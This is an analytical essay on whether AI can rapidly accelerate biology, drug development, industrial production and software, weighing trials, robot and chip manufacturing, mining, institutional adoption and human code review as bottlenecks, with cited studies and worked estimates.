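Amodei accepts that experiments and trials are slow, but he argues that a few discoveries like CRISPR may account for more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as new kinds of microscope and cheap genome sequencing. He expects AI to make such discoveries ten times as common, so that biologists could make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He expects this progress to eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease and perhaps double the human lifespan. He gives four signs that these discoveries are limited by talent, which AI could supply.

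A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people do so repeatedly, which suggests skill. If 50 discoveries fell at random among 10,000 researchers, the chance that anyone made two would be only about 12 per cent. But a scientist who has made one discovery also gets more money, better equipment and better students, which could help explain the repeats. AI could supply the skill, but someone would still have to pay for the equipment.

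Many of the discoveries could also have come years earlier, as with CRISPR, though this is easy to see now that everyone knows which old results mattered. Amodei adds that other scientists often fail to support promising work, which he says happened to the inventor of mRNA vaccines. In such cases somebody already had the idea but lacked support, so more people with good ideas would not have solved the problem. AI might still help funders recognise good ideas.

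Amodei argues that successful projects often began as small efforts or afterthoughts, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money. But most research projects are small, so small projects would produce many of the discoveries even if each had a poor chance. It would be more useful to compare discoveries per dollar, which Amodei doesn't do. Genome sequencing, which is on his list, owes a lot to a public project that cost about $3 billion.

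Finally, Amodei thinks that many of the discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on them all at once. This matters most for speed, because discoveries that do depend on one another have to be made in sequence. If a cure requires six discoveries in order, and each takes two years of experiments, the cure will take 12 years, however many other discoveries AI makes in the meantime. Amodei gives this kind of dependence as one reason he doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into a single year.

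In *Levers for Biological Progress*, an essay replying to Amodei, McCarty argues that slow experiments are probably the greatest bottleneck in biology. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium without trying it. One London laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining its results. McCarty also proposes faster tools, such as a bacterium that divides in less than ten minutes to replace *E. coli*, which takes 20. Amodei expects AI to invent such tools, but McCarty thinks biologists first have to collect much better experimental data, because AI can't yet learn enough about cells without it.

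The signs Amodei cites make it likely that more talent would produce more discoveries, but none shows that the increase would be tenfold. Even with a tenfold increase, few new medicines would reach patients within ten years if trials took as long as they do now. In the 14-year example, a drug discovered on the day powerful AI arrives would reach patients 9.5 years later. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on his expectation that developing a drug will take about a year from start to finish.

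He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. The statistics support this, since a trial of a drug with three times the effect needs only about a ninth as many patients. He also hopes AI will build better animal and cell models, so that companies need fewer rounds of human trials.

But a large effect doesn't shorten every part of a trial. If a drug prevented every fracture, researchers would still have to wait for people on the placebo to break bones. Safety testing also requires many patients. Researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that harms one patient in 1,000.

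A drug can take years to develop even when it works very well. In two Phase 3 trials, about 70 per cent of patients who took zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against about 12 per cent on a placebo. By a standard calculation, fewer than 30 patients would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. Yet Nimbus Therapeutics identified the compound in 2020, and the FDA expects to decide on it in early 2027, about seven years later. Psoriasis is rarely an emergency and other treatments exist, so regulators had less reason to hurry than they did with Covid.

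### AI-designed drugs in trials

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Zasocitinib is the closest, but Nimbus found it with physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, and the company's own head of research rejects the description "first AI-approved drug". These are some of the best-known candidates:

| Drug and developer | Disease | Position in late 2026 |
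|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus, Takeda) | Psoriasis | Passed Phase 3, under FDA review |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Lung scarring | In Phase 3, after lung capacity rose 98 mL on the top dose and fell 20 mL on placebo in Phase 2a |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | In Phase 3 |
| ISM6331 (Insilico Medicine) | Mesothelioma, a cancer | In Phase 1; tumours shrank markedly in 4 of 22 patients |
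| REC-994 (Recursion) | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Dropped in 2025 after an encouraging Phase 2 trial |
| BEN-2293 (BenevolentAI) | Eczema | Failed in Phase 2a in 2023 |
| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | ALS, a nerve disease | Failed in an early trial |
| SGR-2921 (Schrödinger) | Leukaemia | Stopped in Phase 1 in 2025 after two treatment-related deaths |
| DSP-1181 (Exscientia, Sumitomo) | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Dropped in 2022 after Phase 1 |

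The results for ISM6331 come from its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), and the information on most of the failures comes from IntuitionLabs. Discovering a drug quickly doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. The makers of DSP-1181 finished its exploratory research in less than a year, compared with an average of about 4.5 years, but abandoned the drug two years after it entered trials.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs succeeded in Phase 1, far above the historical average. This suggests that AI is good at designing molecules that people can take safely. The gain is modest, because most drugs fail in later phases. If the Phase 1 pass rate rose from 70 to 85 per cent and nothing else changed, about a fifth more drugs would reach approval.

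Phase 2 matters more, because it is usually the first real test of whether the drug treats the disease. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that the same 2024 analysis found a Phase 2 success rate of about 40 per cent, no better than usual. More recently, PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* put the rate at 45 per cent for companies built around AI, against 29 per cent for the industry. If that difference were real and later pass rates stayed the same, about 55 per cent more drugs would be approved.

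But these percentages rest on very few drugs. One 2026 analysis cited by IntuitionLabs counted 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials, only eight of which had completed Phase 2. If four of those eight had succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 84 per cent. Ren Feng, Insilico's chief scientific officer, accepts that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate because too few have completed late-stage trials.

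Some companies now use AI to predict the results of trials. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, shared its predictions for several prominent trials with Reuters in advance and got five of the first six right, missing only pelacarsen, KSL reports. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 11 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence. If such predictions become reliable, companies could avoid many of the trials that would have failed and spend the money on better candidates. The successful drugs would still have to go through trials.

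Rentosertib is expected to spend much longer in trials than it took to discover. Insilico says that its AI found both the target and the molecule in under 18 months. The first volunteer took the drug in late 2021, the Phase 3 trial began in September 2026, and its main results are due in October 2029. That trial has to enrol 320 patients at 47 hospitals, and each patient takes the drug or a placebo for a year. Results from the asthma trials should come slightly earlier, in late 2028 or early 2029. Better AI systems may design many more drugs before then, but they can't bring forward the results of trials already under way.

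## Factories, robots and supply chains

A factory's machines, power and materials limit how much it can make. Better planning can raise output, but smarter managers won't get ten times as many cars out of a plant that already runs day and night. That would take more plants, and the steel, machine tools and electricity for them have to come from existing mines, factories and power stations.

The number of people also limits growth today, because a new factory needs staff. If robots could do the work, that limit would disappear, and machines could build machines that build more machines. The speed of an industrial takeoff would then depend on how long the whole system takes to double.

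Suppose the world has one million general-purpose robots, able to do most manual jobs, and people want a billion. That thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which would take ten years at one doubling a year or ten months at one a month. Factories would have to build half a billion robots during the last doubling. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) count six planetary reducers in a typical humanoid robot. These are gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes about three million of them a year, and half a billion robots would need three billion. As the number of robots grows, the world would therefore also need more gearbox factories, more machine tools to equip them and more mines to supply the metal.

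The doubling time depends on how much new equipment the existing equipment can make, and on how long new equipment takes to start working. If each machine makes *a* new machines a year, and each new machine needs *L* years before it can start, the growth rate *g* satisfies:

g = a × e^(−g × L)

The doubling time is about 0.69/g. With a delay of one year, it falls much more slowly as machines become more productive:

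| New machines per machine per year | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 months | 14.7 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 4.8 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 2.5 months |

Making the machines a hundred times as productive shortens the doubling time a hundredfold with no delay, but only about sixfold with a one-year delay. The doubling time can still be shorter than the delay, because builders can start many more factories each month than the month before.

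### Forethought's three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, divides an industrial takeoff into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. This estimate comes from multiplying three rough guesses: individual workers become twice as productive, better-run organisations triple output, and the number of manual workers doubles as AI takes over office jobs.

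The guesses come from differences between average and excellent workers and firms. Multiplying them assumes that the machines can handle the extra work. If a furnace limits a steelworks' output, twice as many workers with twice the skill won't produce four times as much steel. Firms also differ for reasons that better management can't remove, such as location. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses US figures in which a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than an average one. Binder thinks AI could close about a third of such gaps. That would raise an average plant's output by about 15 per cent, far below Forethought's tripling, although the two estimates may not measure quite the same thing.

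In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the number of robots could at first double about once a year. First, US manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings to produce about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, so it took about two years to produce as much value as they were worth. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI management to shorten this. Second, they calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost at a good manual worker's wage. The simple answer is five months, which they lengthen to about a year after several corrections.

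Both methods use money as a stand-in for machines. The $2.6 trillion includes the output of biscuit factories, which can't make lathes. A robot's earnings also depend on how scarce labour is, and would fall as robots multiplied. Davidson and Hadshar are less definite in an appendix, where they expect the first doublings to take "a few years".

The third stage is faster replication. Manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they make more of something, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the robots, and each of the first three takes a year. The next three then take 18 months in total, and the three after that take nine months. Going from a million robots to a billion takes about 5.4 years, instead of ten at a constant growth rate. It takes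 two years if the growth rate doubles after every doubling of the robots, and 7.5 years if it doubles after every five.

Davidson and Hadshar think very small machines could eventually double in days or weeks. They note that fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that such animals prove physical things can double quickly, but calls the comparison weak evidence about AI. A fly grows from food that other organisms have already made, and it can't build a power station. Learning curves are also weak evidence for doubling times this short. Davidson and Hadshar's most aggressive extrapolation gives a doubling time of less than a second, which mainly shows that the curves stop being a useful guide before that point.

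### How fast today's methods could grow

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes a more detailed estimate from US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other, such as how much electricity and machinery go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables record how much equipment each industry holds. Binder uses these to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if robots and computers did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made. He finds that it could double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

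This calculation assumes no new technology apart from the AI and robots. Output could grow so much faster than today because the present economy consumes about four-fifths of what it makes and uses much of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. The cost of robots makes little difference. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computers cost ten times as much, the doubling time would still be just over two years.

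Robots could also revive old production methods. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with expensive machines, so a steel mill in 1947 needed more workers but less equipment per tonne of steel than a modern one. If robot labour were cheap, the older mill would be the better investment. Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, assuming the best methods from several decades, shorter-lived equipment and no offices or canteens.

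These speeds apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry, and today's economy would first have to shift toward it. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold, and switching to electricity at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

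Some work might still need people. Binder argues that if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could move to that one. Like Jones, he assumes that people can move freely between tasks. But former drivers and clerks wouldn't help much if the remaining task were polishing mirrors for chipmaking machines.

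The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible conclusion from growth theory. They find that automating production so that machines can replicate would dramatically raise growth, but automating research alone might not. Neither result shows when machines will be able to do all this work. Binder's tables are good evidence that the amount of equipment that industry needs would not by itself rule out yearly doublings, but much weaker evidence that the doublings would happen, because he assumes the automation that makes them possible.

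### A power system that doubles in weeks

Energy is the slowest part of Binder's self-copying economy, because power stations take a lot of energy to build. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, for example, needs ten days to generate the energy used to make it. An economy that runs on such panels can't keep growing faster than the panels can supply the energy to make their replacements and additional panels.

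Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors, which is wasteful if the whole stock of panels doubles every few months. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder designs a panel that has to last only one year. It is a plastic film that robots roll out on the ground and fasten with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light very well, replace the silicon in ordinary panels. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, takes four megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts, so it generates the energy used to make it in about 28 hours.

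Cables, converters, batteries and transmission lines need far more energy than the panel. For a system with overnight storage and a line 1,000 kilometres long, Binder's successive calculations give these results:

| Included in the calculation | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make the power system | 7 days |
| Energy to make the factories as well | 13 days |
| Time to process materials and build the factories | 16 days |

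Across four designs, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even with a delay of up to twelve days at every link in the supply chain.

Several parts of the design are still unproven. Perovskite cells of this type have reached 28 per cent efficiency in the laboratory, but they aren't made at commercial scale, and here they would have to survive a year outdoors behind very thin protective layers. The batteries use a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Binder used the AI model Claude to work out the lightest factory for each step. For the ten most important steps, comparable industries today have between 0.7 and 3.4 times as much energy tied up in equipment, relative to what they process, as in his designs. Errors of that size would lengthen the doubling time, but it would probably still be weeks or a few months.

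Materials would become a problem sooner than the doubling time suggests. At 100 terawatts, roughly five times the world's present energy use, the panels would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain. A system that started at 18 terawatts and doubled every 16 days would reach 100 terawatts in about 40 days. Binder suggests taking iodine from seawater and designing panels without caesium. Both seem possible, but somebody would have to build the new extraction plants or prove the new design in time.

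Even free energy would not make the rest of industry double in weeks. With today's methods, it would cut the shortest doubling time for Binder's automated economy only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He thinks more complex products, such as robots, vehicles and chips, might hold growth back more than energy does. His solar design therefore puts an upper limit on how far energy must slow an industrial takeoff, but doesn't predict how fast the takeoff would be.

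### Chip plants, data centres and power

Chip plants are among the slowest factories to build. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC started building its first large plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production in late 2024. In Japan, it opened a plant less than two years after work began, but needed most of another year to start volume production. Making a chip can take more than a thousand steps, which engineers have to adjust until enough of the chips work.

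One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* objected that chip production might hold up the industrial takeoff, perhaps at the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that builders can offset long delays by starting more plants. Another reader suggested that older, simpler chips might be much easier to produce quickly than the most advanced ones. Binder added that he hadn't studied chips in detail and might have missed a bottleneck within a larger industry.

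His answer depends on how much computing an artificial worker needs. He assumes that one eight-chip server, costing $425,000 with its share of the data centre, can replace more than 100 people. The estimate of the brain's computing power behind this figure has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. If an artificial worker needed 100 times as much computing as he assumes, the server would replace only about 1.3 people and take more than five years to pay for itself at $30 an hour. Better algorithms could reduce the need for chips, but the size of the chip bottleneck is much less certain than the size of the steel one. (Chips also limit AI research itself, which is a separate problem.)

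A data centre can be built faster than a chip plant. In 2024 the AI company xAI got its first large data centre running in 122 days by installing the computers in a disused appliance factory in Memphis. It brought in mobile gas turbines because the local grid couldn't supply enough power quickly. Working around these bottlenecks still required an empty factory, available turbines and chips that another company had already made.

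In 2026, memory chips were scarce and their prices had risen steeply because of demand from AI data centres. Three companies make nearly all of the world's main type of computer memory, and a new plant takes years to reach full production. Developers also had to wait for grid connections, transformers and large gas turbines. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected to invest about $760 billion that year, according to The Korea Times, so a lack of money did not seem to be the cause.

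Binder leaves such queues out of his estimates because a backlog of orders reflects how many customers are waiting, rather than how long a turbine takes to make. This is right for the long run, since the queue can disappear if manufacturers double their capacity, even if each turbine takes just as long to make. But the queue still slows the first years of a takeoff, and manufacturers may hesitate to expand if they fear that demand will collapse before a new factory opens. AI might help them forecast demand or persuade investors to take the risk, but they would still have to build the factory before it could supply any turbines.

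### Mines, ports and single suppliers

Opening a mine takes even longer. Finding a deposit and showing that it is worth mining typically takes more than a decade. Planning and permits then take nearly two years, and construction about two and a half. Round-the-clock robot crews could shorten construction, and better analysis might find deposits sooner, but drilling and moving rock would still take time.

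The economy can still double every year when a mine takes three years to build, provided builders start enough mines now to supply an economy eight times as large when they open. Mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of US output, so an automated economy would have the resources to build far more mines than it currently needs. But for the first three years it would have to rely on existing mines, recycled metal and substitutes. Planners would also have to guess which metals new machines will need three doublings later.

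Transport imposes a similar delay. A container ship takes two or three weeks to cross the Pacific, not counting any wait at the port. If the power system doubled every 16 days, it could more than double while a shipment of parts was at sea. Binder's fastest estimates therefore assume that the factories are close together. Building such a cluster takes time, and today's supply chains are far more spread out. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it gets their mirrors from one supplier, the German company Zeiss.

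### Know-how that nobody has written down

Zeiss's drawings would not be enough for a second supplier to make those mirrors. Noah Smith writes that if one of the mirrors were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. He says nobody at Zeiss could fully explain how the company achieves this, because hundreds of employees each know different small tricks, some without realising it. He thinks China would otherwise have stolen the method or hired people to reveal it. He gives a similar explanation for China's lead in refining rare earths, metals that are hard to separate because they are chemically so alike. Chinese refiners have spent four decades learning to separate them cheaply.

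This seems to make it harder for AI to build an industrial base from published knowledge. The missing information isn't in the text AI systems learn from, so a system could have read every paper on optics and still make poor mirrors.

Smith replies that AI might learn the tricks by watching. If an American refinery gave its staff smart glasses and sensor gloves and put sensors throughout the plant, an AI system could combine the data with the quality of each batch, suggest small changes and learn from the results. It might find that one worker always waits a little longer before opening a valve, and that her batches are purer. No human expert could follow so many people and measurements at once.

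The reply is plausible, but it applies best to a company that already has the skill. Zeiss could record its own staff and use the recordings to train robots in a second factory, which could save years of apprenticeship. This would matter a lot for an industrial takeoff, because machines could then copy the know-how. A competitor couldn't put sensors in Zeiss's workshops, so it would have to rediscover the techniques by experiment. Experiments can also be slow. For example, a rare-earth refinery passes liquids through a long chain of tanks, which can take weeks to settle after a change. AI may need fewer trials than people did, but Smith offers no evidence yet of how many fewer.

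Unwritten knowledge is one of the issues in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, where Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could run their own factories, mines and chip plants without human help. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen.

### Robots in late 2026

General-purpose robots are still far from doing most manual work. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson wrote in *How exposed is work to robotics?* (October 2026) that humanoid robots had yet to show they could contribute to meaningful manipulation tasks. They also noted that installing a robot and fitting it into a workplace can be a bigger obstacle than its price. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Output had been doubling every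 six months, but Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend because it started from such a small base. Production of robotic arms, which do useful work in many factories, was about 570,000 a year and doubling every eight years.

Robots may be limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots. Binder infers that a machine can do skilled work if something competent controls it. AI systems can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. This is one of the better arguments that more intelligence would help in the physical world, since better control could make existing hardware much more useful. But people mostly use remote-controlled arms where they can't safely or easily go themselves, so these examples don't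 show that the arms work as quickly or as cheaply as human hands.

Even if the problem of controlling robots were solved tomorrow, it would still take years to build them in large numbers. Denain and Rivière imagine that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, they think, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would require unusual luck. They assume human managers and largely ignore robots that help build other robots, so superintelligent management might do better. At 10 million a year, building a billion robots would take a century, so getting there sooner depends much more on further doublings of production than on the first factories.

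### What the Manhattan Project cost

Mukunda, who compared Langley with the Wrights, also uses the Manhattan Project to test what brilliant people can do alone. In The Korea Times he cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4 per cent of the project's cost, which was almost $2 billion. About 80 per cent went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that scientists were essential to making the bomb but could not have made it alone.

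The figures show that a bomb needed much more than physicists, but not the marginal return to intelligence, which is how much a little more or better thinking would have added. Los Alamos took 4 per cent of the budget, and the project could not have produced a bomb without it. But doubling the laboratory's staff might have achieved very little if the designers were already waiting for uranium. And if the managers divided the money well, an extra dollar would have done as much good at the laboratory as at the plants, even though the plants received 20 times as much.

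The Manhattan Project's two kinds of bomb had different bottlenecks. The uranium bomb was ready except for its uranium by early May 1945, and the plants needed until July to produce enough. Better designers could not have shortened that wait. In 1944, physicists discovered that their simple design for the plutonium bomb wouldn't work, and they had to develop a much harder one. Better thinking could have saved time on the new design, though it also needed many tests with explosives.

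Much of the project's thinking also took place outside Los Alamos. Copper was scarce during the war, so engineers wound the magnets of one uranium plant with about 14,000 tons of silver borrowed from the US Treasury. In 1944 Oppenheimer realised that a process the project had neglected could partly enrich uranium before it reached the main plants, and builders had a new plant running within months. Both ideas made the 80 per cent more productive, but they relied on silver, steam and construction crews that the country already had.

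### Converting car factories

The United States reorganised its existing industry on a far larger scale during the Second World War. Car companies stopped making cars for civilians in early 1942 and turned their staff, suppliers and machine tools to weapons. Denain and Rivière compare how fast production grew before and after several sudden increases in military demand. Their growth rates imply the doubling times in the last column:

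| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| Small drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |
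| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 times | 16 months |

Output of one kind of product can therefore double in less than a year under human management. The American economy as a whole grew far more slowly, because much of the increase in tanks and planes came from making fewer other things. Converting factories can start an industrial takeoff quickly, but it stops helping once all the useful ones have been converted. Some wartime products also came from new factories. Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run took about three years from the start of construction to reach its peak of roughly one aircraft an hour. Synthetic rubber started from almost nothing and took four years to become a large industry, despite enormous government spending.

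Modern car plants can change products quite quickly. Ford converted one in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory produces about as many robots per square foot as a car factory produces cars. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so converting every car plant might yield about 80 million robots a year. At that rate, making a billion robots would take more than 12 years, unless the robots also built new factories.

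Car plants also don't make enough precision reducers, the gearboxes that humanoid robots need. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise production of these gearboxes 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. On those figures, manufacturers would run out of gearboxes long before they ran out of car factories to convert.

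## Organisations, law and human consent

People can hold up a technology that already works. Someone may have to check it before anyone relies on it, organisations may have to change what their staff do, and owners, officials or voters may have to give permission. A better thinker can often do the checking or speed it up. Reorganising a company is harder to speed up, because its staff and customers have to learn new habits. Even a better thinker may be unable to get permission from people who understand the proposal and expect to lose from it.

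Software is a good test of how much these human limits matter because it faces almost no physical limits. A program needs no steel or trial patients, and its developer can send it to millions of users in minutes. If AI greatly increases the amount of code but not of useful software, human limits are probably the main reason.

### Who checks the code

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they become part of the program. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or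 2.09 times as many. AI may not explain all of this increase. The researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month and estimated that AI had made them about 1.46 times as productive by this measure.

The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The study's percentages imply roughly these figures for every 100 pull requests at the start:

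| Pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |

The number of pull requests with a written human comment grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer did about as much careful reviewing as before. Most of the extra code got either approval without a written comment or no human review. The company met its target by requiring less human review per change.

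This did no obvious harm, as the share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise. But He and colleagues couldn't measure defects directly, or how hard the code will be to maintain in a few years. The AI reviewers may have been good enough to replace people, or the problems may not have appeared yet. The company had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so the researchers regard its productivity gain as an upper bound rather than an average.

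Human review has also declined in some other places. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but fewer than 30 per cent of those from "fleet operators", the contributors whose work was most heavily automated. This contrast overstates the effect of AI, because people had reviewed only about half of the fleet operators' work in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

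Most developers still keep a person involved in code review. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, but only 13 to 23 per cent had let it write review comments on its own.

Better thinking can probably remove much of the bottleneck in code review, since finding faults in code is a thinking task. But a reviewer also learns how the program works and takes some responsibility for it. A software company can decide that it no longer needs a person for this, but in hospitals and engineering firms the law often requires a qualified human to sign off on the work.

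### More code than software

Reviewing is only one step between writing code and releasing software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The first tools completed lines as the developer typed. Later tools, called agents, could write and edit whole files or work through a task alone.

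| Stage | With autocomplete | With autocomplete and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 times | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 1.5 times | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 1.1 times | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases, the versions that developers publish, rose by only 30 per cent. Busy developers may be more likely to try new tools, which would exaggerate both figures. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool without AI, also made 23 per cent more commits in the long run, but that increase is too small to explain the whole effect of AI.

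Demirer and colleagues estimated how strongly each stage depends on human work. Their result corresponds to a complementarity parameter θ of about −3, a stronger bottleneck than the −1 Jones used for research. In their best-fitting model, each stage depends about three-quarters on what the previous stage supplies and one-quarter on new human effort. With those values, even infinitely fast code-writing would raise the number of releases by only about 10 per cent, roughly the gain autocomplete had already achieved.

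Agents raised releases further, which fits the model only if the agents also did some of the work at later stages. This supports the workaround argument, because the bottleneck moved as AI became able to do more of the tasks. It also means that a θ estimated from autocomplete is a poor guide to what a system that can do every stage would achieve. The model is simple, and the researchers don't claim it describes exactly how people make software.

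Counting releases may also understate the gain, because some releases contain more improvements than others. The researchers therefore also looked at app stores. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

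Many of the new apps may be poor, in which case better AI could help. But people also have limited time to find and try apps, and even a large number of excellent ones would have to compete for it. Demirer and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right. The figures also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where AI might save money without adding anything to an app store.

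### The Bun rewrite

One large software project did go much faster with AI. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, was written in a language called Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, a language that prevents many kinds of memory error. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes supervising up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time as they translated 535,496 lines of code. The work took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

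Sumner didn't read all of the roughly one million lines of new code. He relied mainly on tests the team had already written for the old version. They contain more than a million checks on some systems, and they work whatever language Bun is written in. The AI could therefore find out whether it had succeeded without asking a person. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the first translation took about two days. Most of the remaining time went into getting the translated code to work.

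At least two other copies of Claude also reviewed each piece of code, seeing the changes but not the reasoning behind them. Extra reviewers help most if they make different mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of the faults will together miss only 1 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but nearly 10 per cent if they tend to miss the same faults. The reviewers caught many bugs, but Sumner knows of 19 new faults that got past both them and the tests. The team has since fixed all 19.

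The task was also unusual because the old program already defined what the new one should do, so nobody had to work out what users wanted or persuade them to change their habits. Sumner could decide on his own to merge the code. Anthropic owns Bun and gave him early access to an unreleased model, so he also has an interest in the result he reports.

Even so, Sumner wasn't yet confident enough to release the Rust version when he merged it on 14 May 2026. On 19 July, the programmer Simon Willison found that Bun's latest official release was still the version from 12 May. Willison (2026) also confirmed on his own computer that Anthropic was already using the Rust version inside its coding tool. The wait for an official release had by then lasted at least 66 days, six times as long as the rewrite took.

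Bun shows that checking can be fast when people have already written automated tests for what counts as correct. Much other work has no such tests. A company that wants a better way to handle complaints, for example, has to find out what its customers and staff will accept.

### Changing how organisations work

Narayanan and Kapoor think that organisations will limit how quickly AI affects the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish advances in AI methods, the development of useful applications and the adoption of those applications, each of which happens at its own pace. They expect AI to transform the economy and society "on the timescale of decades", because people and institutions have to learn to use new tools and adapt their rules and habits to them.

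Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product that makes them useful. Early adopters then use the editor to make simple apps. In the last stage, adaptation, people change what they do because the technology exists, perhaps by having software made for each person.

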